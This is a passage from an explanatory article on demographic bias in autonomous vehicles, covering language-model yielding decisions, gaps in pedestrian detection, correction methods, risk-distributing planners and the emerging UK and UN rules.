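Once a driving system has detected a pedestrian, its planner must decide whether to stop. Human drivers in the United States yield less often to Black pedestrians than to white ones, according to research cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one cited study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross.

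Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, hoping the models' broad knowledge will help in unusual situations. Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark, FairYield, to test whether such models also treat pedestrians differently. They started with real images in which one pedestrian was about to cross, had a model describe each scene, and removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender. They also discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios.

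They then added a description of the pedestrian, such as "female" or "wheelchair user", and asked each model whether to stop. Because only the description changed, this is the same kind of experiment as the one used to calculate the causal discrimination score.

Qwen-3, a model small enough to run inside a car, stopped in 92% of scenarios when the text gave no gender (a separate condition from "unclear" gender) and in 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Because the scenarios were otherwise identical, adding "female" must have turned a stop into a decision to drive on in at least 31% of them, and adding "paralysed" must have done so in at least 82%.

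The result for "paralysed" may come partly from contradictory text. A scenario that describes someone walking into the road makes little sense if the person is paralysed, and the model may predict that they will not cross. Impossible applicants cause the same problem in tests of lending software. Contradictory text does not explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, since neither condition prevents walking.

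The other three models stopped almost every time. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of scenarios with a paralysed pedestrian and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, but less often for several disability and age labels. GPT-4o, the only large model in the test and now an old one, stopped more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones, by about half a percentage point, or roughly 16 scenarios.

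Yoldas and colleagues tested each difference at the 5% level, but FairYield makes many comparisons. The disability test alone has 14 conditions, which make 91 pairs, so four or five could appear significant by chance. Qwen-3's gaps are far too large for this to matter, but GPT-4o's half-point gap needs more caution.

Some proposed driving systems convert camera images to text before deciding what to do. This text could give the planner a pedestrian's gender even if no engineer intended it. The model that described the scenes for FairYield included the pedestrian's gender in 258 of 3,346 cases without being prompted to.

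### The test for models that use images

Changing only one characteristic of a person in a photograph is harder than changing a word, so FairYield compares how often an image model stops for pedestrians whom the model itself has placed in different groups. FairYield first asks the model whether the pedestrian in a photograph intends to cross, and whether the car must stop for them to cross safely. If the model answers yes to both, FairYield asks separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics are.

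The differences did not follow a single pattern:

| Model | Typical stopping rate | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black pedestrians, 10% for white ones |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for the lightest skin, 0% for the darkest |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians, under 4% for most other groups |

Qwen-2.5-VL's result resembles the bias found in American drivers, but SPHINX favoured Black pedestrians over white ones. The models may have learned some biases from human writing and pictures, but FairYield gives little evidence that they copied human driving habits.

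The low stopping rates are a more basic problem. Each model had already said that the car needed to stop, yet even Qwen-3-VL usually then said that it should not. These models are unsafe as drivers in this form, and a bias found in such inconsistent answers may not appear in a system that works.

The image test also depends on the model's own guesses about people's characteristics. If a model tends to label people in shadow as dark-skinned and is also less likely to stop for them, the test will report a skin-tone difference even if skin tone had no influence on the decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may affect the results and consider the text test more robust. They could not use the image test on GPT-4o because the model refused to make these guesses.

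The wording of the question may matter too. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five image models for bias and concluded that such tests need several versions of each question. FairYield used only one wording to ask whether the car should stop. Apart from GPT-4o, the models it tested had only about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and it gave them no examples or other preparation for driving. A developer would need to repeat the test with the exact model and instructions that a car will use.

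### From research models to cars on the road

None of these studies tested a finished car. Jie Zhang, who worked on the detector study, argued in a King's College London press release that carmakers' systems very likely share the detectors' problems because they usually build on the same open-source software. The suspicion is reasonable, but manufacturers train their systems on their own data, and many cars also use radar or lidar, which don't depend on visible light.

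A car also sees each pedestrian in many successive images, and a detector that misses a child in one image is likely to miss the same child in the next, because a child who is small and half hidden usually stays that way from one image to the next. Suppose a detector misses 44% of children in each image. It would miss the same child in ten images in a row about 0.03% of the time if the misses were independent (0.44¹⁰), and 44% of the time if it missed the same children in every image. The real risk is somewhere between the two, and tests on single images can't determine where.

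A test on a closed track would come closer to measuring how the car responds to different pedestrians. Testers could place adult-sized and child-sized dummies at the same spot, vary the light, clothing and pose, and record how far away the car is when it begins to brake. That distance depends on every stage of the system, and it reflects the effect of late detection, which a miss rate leaves out. Adding a dummy in a wheelchair would cover wheelchair users, who are largely absent from the image datasets.

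Crash records measure harm directly, but they are hard to compare between groups without knowing how often the cars encounter each group. If a company's cars had hit 10 children and 40 adults, the children could still be at greater risk, because far fewer children may have crossed in front of the cars. The company's driving logs could show how many people in each group did. They could also show how far away each pedestrian was when the car first detected them, which could help the company find a gap between children and adults before it appeared in the crash records.

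## Correct a driving system, and see where the methods fail

A developer whose cars detect children later than adults can change the images that train the detector, the minimum confidence for accepting a detection, or the planner that decides how to drive. Some corrections for lending data also work on images. Corrections for lending outputs mostly fail, because they adjust decisions about known applicants, and a car can't adjust its response to a person it hasn't detected.

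### Give some people more weight in training

A detector learns by reducing its total error on the training images. In the BDD100K images that Wilson and colleagues labelled, light-skinned pedestrians outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1, so errors on light-skinned people can make up most of that total. To counter this, the researchers multiplied errors on dark-skinned pedestrians by 2, 3, 5 or 10 and trained a detector ten times at each setting. Each score in the first pair below is an average over ten overlap standards, from 50% to 95%.

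| Weight on dark-skinned pedestrians | Average score: light, dark | Gap | Score at 75% overlap: light, dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 54.6, 51.8 | 2.8 | 59.8, 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 55.3, 53.3 | 2.0 | 60.8, 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 55.8, 53.9 | 1.9 | 63.4, 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 56.4, 53.9 | 2.5 | 63.0, 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 55.8, 54.0 | 1.8 | 62.1, 56.3 | 5.8 |

Every weight above 1 raised both groups' scores, so the gap shrank without levelling down. But most of the gap at 75% overlap remained. The test also included only 100 dark-skinned people, too few to choose between the weights. The improvement for light-skinned people suggests that the extra weight may have improved the detector's recognition of people in general. Training it with extra weight on all pedestrians would show whether the choice of group mattered.

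Results from other image tasks are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared 13 corrections on photographs of celebrities' faces. Resampling, which changes how often each group appears in the training data, left an accuracy gap of 7.0 points, up from 6.8 without correction. Ten of the 13 methods widened the gap. The method that narrowed it most, to 5.9 points, lowered accuracy for both the worst-served group, from 83.8% to 83.2%, and the best-served group, from 90.5% to 89.1%.

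*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a similar failure in software that estimates people's ages. When the developers showed the model images of children ten times as often, its results on adults worsened faster than its results on children improved. They then trained a specialist model on 119,233 images of children, which also seemed to fail until they discovered that they had been scoring it on people of all ages.

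A car can't pass a child's image to a specialist model before it has found the child. It could run a general detector and a child detector on every image and accept detections from either, but it would then also accept the false alarms of both.

### Find or create the missing images

Giving a group extra weight doesn't help if the group never appears in the training images. *X World* (2021) reported that people with disabilities were entirely absent from large vision datasets, including those for pedestrian detection. Dangerous situations involving them, such as a wheelchair user crossing a junction on a dark night, are rarer still. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that adapt to vulnerable pedestrians, found no labels for children, older people or wheelchair users in three common pedestrian datasets. The researchers knew of only one public dataset that labels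 all three groups, and they used it to train five detectors further.

Simulated images are an alternative. *WheelPose* (2024) used them to improve software that locates the joints of wheelchair users. One existing model had placed a wheelchair user's shins on their hand and had failed to detect a wheelchair dancer. *DiverSim* (Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that generates labelled images of street scenes with varied pedestrians and conditions. A developer would still have to test the detector on real people, because it might learn features that only simulated figures have.

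Models that link images to written descriptions may reduce the need for labelled examples. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025) reports that one such model, Grounding DINO, has identified wheelchair users, but that research on detecting people with mobility aids remains scarce.

Adding more images of children may not be enough to make detectors find them as reliably as adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing detectors missed children more often than adults, and it suggests two reasons. Children are scarce in street images, partly because they are often at school when the cameras are running. They are also small, and they run, play and bend down more than adults do. More images should help with scarcity and unusual movements, but a distant child will still fill very few pixels. Pathiraja and colleagues mention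 earlier attempts to narrow the age gap by collecting different data, but those attempts used older kinds of detector.

Wilson and colleagues' validation images included only 15 dark-skinned pedestrians at night, too few to show whether extra night images had helped. Better headlights might be a more direct remedy, since Li and colleagues found that brighter scenes could improve both detection and equality between groups.

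### Why value repair does not work on images

Feldman and colleagues' repair gives the same value to people from different groups who have the same rank within their groups. This makes sense for a column such as income, which means the same thing in every record, but a pixel may show road in one image and a face in the next. Giving that pixel the same brightness distribution in pictures of children and adults would change little, because the arrangement of thousands of pixels identifies a child. The two coins in the earlier example posed the same problem, since only their combination revealed the group.

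Repairing whole records accounts for combinations of values, but it would pair a picture of a child with one of an adult and move both towards a midpoint. Doing this pixel by pixel produces a double exposure that resembles neither.

The repair also has the wrong aim here. It removes signs of group membership so that a lender can't act on them, but a detector needs every available sign that a child is in the road. Relabelling is also unsuitable, because the label "person" records a fact and a developer should change it only where it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues found a small number of such mistakes in BDD100K.

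### Lower the threshold for everyone

A lower minimum confidence finds more people but causes more false alarms. Suppose a test drive passes 1,000 adults and 100 children, with these invented results:

| Minimum confidence | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 20 points | 20 |
| 0.3 | 50 (5%) | 18 (18%) | 13 points | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 (2%) | 8 (8%) | 6 points | 900 |

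Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 62 more people but adds 80 false alarms, or about 1.3 for each additional person found. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 finds another 40 people but adds 20 false alarms for each one. If the car braked hard at every detection, the vehicles behind might hit it. A planner can reduce this danger by easing off the accelerator after a weak detection and braking hard only if the next few images confirm it.

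Both groups benefit from each step, and the gap between them narrows from 20 points to 6. But children start out three times as likely as adults to be missed and end up four times as likely. A developer who looked only at this ratio would reject a change that finds 22 more of every 100 children.

Switching to a better detector can reduce missed pedestrians more than lowering the threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 cut the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, from 60.6% to 34.1%. Cascade R-CNN missed only 10.8% of pedestrians even at 0.75.

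### Why group thresholds fail

Using a lower threshold only for children would require knowing which people are children. Reject-option classification and the equalized-odds method both start with a list of applicants whose groups the lender knows, but a child the detector misses is not on any such list. Software could guess the age of the figure in each uncertain box, but its guesses would be least reliable for the small, blurred and half-hidden figures that detectors miss. It would be more practical to use box height and accept small boxes at a lower confidence, which would help detect both children and distant adults but again cause more false alarms.

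Equalized odds has a further problem because it requires equal false positive rates across groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that a false detection contains no person, so it doesn't belong to any group. Equal opportunity still works as a measure, since it needs only miss rates.

Forcing the miss rates to match could do harm even if software could tell children from adults perfectly. At a minimum of 0.5, the software could match the rates by ignoring 200 of the 900 adults it had detected, which would raise the adults' miss rate to 30%. Unlike granting a loan from a fixed budget, detecting an adult takes nothing away from anyone else, so ignoring a detected adult endangers that person without making anyone safer.

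Corrections that balance results over many decisions also give no guidance in a single encounter. A lender that has approved too few people from group B can approve more of them next month, but a car that failed to stop for one child can't make up for it by stopping for another, which it had to do anyway. A miss rate over thousands of encounters can reveal a fault in the detector, but the remedy is to repair it.

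Stopping for someone waiting at the kerb is more like lending, because the driver often has a choice and one group may wait longer on average. Here a developer can keep personal descriptions from the planner. Yoldas and colleagues removed pedestrians' gender from their scene descriptions by hand, and software could do the same in a car. Removing "child" or "wheelchair user" would be harder to justify, because a child may run into the road and a wheelchair user can't step back out of the way.

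### Planners that distribute risk

Some planners consider how each possible manoeuvre would affect everyone nearby. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known design. This planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm from US crash data, using the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

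The planner rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one exists. It then chooses the path with the lowest total cost, which covers comfort and travel time as well as risk. For n road users with risks R and possible harms H, the three main risk terms are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}.$$

J_B is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between two people. J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The factor γ, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of that harm.

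Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. With invented risks in thousandths, the options might be:

| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

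Waiting is at least as good as the other paths on every risk term, so its only disadvantage is lost time. If the car overtakes, average risk favours neither path. The equality term favours passing wide, but the worst-harm term favours passing close, because passing wide risks a head-on collision, which would be more severe. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public debate.

The equality term can cause levelling down. If the car passed close to the cyclist and also raised the oncoming driver's risk from 0 to 1, the average risk would rise by 0.33 but the average difference would fall by 0.67. With equal weights, the planner would prefer this path even though it makes nobody safer. To prevent this for any number of road users, the weight on equality has to be less than half the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations.

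A fourth term gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. It never removes their risk entirely, and it also counts slightly against heavy vehicles. But young children are more likely than adults to run into the road without looking, so a rule that doesn't use age could still give children less protection.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which counted only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under both planners, but the risk to others was lower under theirs, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Harm from simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but harm to other road users as a whole was similar under both planners, and there were few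 crashes to compare. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that one situation can carry different risks for the people involved. For example, when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planned path may be exact, but the other driver does not know it. The paper's planner therefore estimates risk from each road user's perspective as well as the car's.

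In 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, a planner that gave equal weight to its own risk and the average risk to others was tested against one that minimised only its own risk. The balanced planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall because it put its own car in so much danger.

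These percentages are the planner's estimates of risk, not counts of crashes. The other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move. The results show that a planner can shift risk away from people outside the car with a modest increase in risk for those inside, but they don't compare children with adults or wheelchair users with people on foot.

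A planner that distributes risk can't correct a gap in detection, because it takes into account only the people the car has detected. A child the car fails to detect adds nothing to the average, the differences or the worst harm. If the software that predicts people's movements learned mainly from people on foot, it may also underestimate the risk to a wheelchair user.

### One fault in every car

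The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu has argued that driving software can turn small biases into structural discrimination, because many cars make the same choice in the same situation. Human drivers have biases too, but they differ from one another. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a respondent to a British government call for evidence raised a similar concern that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

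A rare fault can cause frequent failures across a large fleet. Suppose a fault causes one extra dangerous failure in every million encounters with children. A driver who passes ten children a day would take about 270 years to cause one, but a fleet of 100,000 cars, each passing as many, would cause one every day. The same people would also be affected repeatedly. If a detector doesn't recognise someone's unusual wheelchair, every car of that model on their daily route may fail to detect them.

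A fleet can still be much safer than human drivers on average. In a consultation paper published under the same title, the Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. But some groups of pedestrians could be no safer than before. If wheelchair users accounted for 2% of pedestrian injury crashes with human drivers, all of those crashes could still be happening within the remaining 8%. Nothing in the figures suggests that this happened, but only separate figures for each group could rule it out.

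Because the cars run the same software, an update can also correct a fault in all of them at once, which is impossible with human drivers. A bad correction would spread just as fast, so a developer has reason to test an update on recorded drives and then on a few cars before releasing it to the whole fleet.

### The German rule against personal distinctions

Some corrections conflict with a rule that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017. The rule prohibits software from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Germany wrote a similar ban into its road traffic law in 2021.

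Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their harm estimates partly to comply with such requirements. But the same impact is usually more dangerous for an 80-year-old than for a 30-year-old, so a planner that ignores age will underestimate the older person's risk. Paths that appear to treat the two equally may therefore treat them unequally.

The rule applies only when the car can't protect everyone and must choose whom to protect. It forbids swerving towards an adult to spare a child, for example, but it doesn't prevent a developer from measuring miss rates by age or adding images of children to the training data. It also allows extra care in ordinary driving, such as braking earlier for a child. German traffic law already requires such care from drivers, who must slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help.

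Whether ranking road users is acceptable depends on the characteristics the ranking uses. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk of each in turn. Such a ranking can put pedestrians ahead of lorries because pedestrians are more exposed, but putting younger pedestrians ahead of older ones would break the rule for unavoidable accidents.

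### What regulators require

Great Britain is developing a more direct requirement on fairness between road users. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and take it into account when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles on June 17, 2026. Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, including people at greater risk, such as children, older adults and disabled people.

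The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reported that the final statement would go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft doesn't define a group of road users or a disproportionate increase. If self-driving cars reduced adults' risk by 80% and children's by only 20%, children's risk would not have increased, so the cars might still comply with Principle 6. This wording has the advantage of giving manufacturers no reason to make adults less safe for the sake of equality.

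The principles grew out of the department's earlier call for evidence, which had 80 respondents, none of them a disability organisation. Of the 59 people and organisations that answered a question about including a principle on equality and fairness, 85% were in favour and 10% against. Some opponents thought that fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that planned United Nations rules already covered it. Other respondents worried that cars would fail to recognise wheelchair users, or that sensors would miss children because they are short.

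The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash comparisons for a small group, such as wheelchair users, will take even longer to become reliable. Respondents suggested recording near misses and how well vehicles detect different kinds of road user, which would provide evidence sooner. The transport secretary must report every year on how the vehicles perform, but the draft doesn't say whether those reports will give separate results for children or disabled people.

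The United Nations regulation on automated driving would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with evidence and monitor their vehicles in use. In June, the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A manufacturer could meet a standard based on average safety while one group remained at greater risk, so regulators can require fairness only if they ask for results by group.
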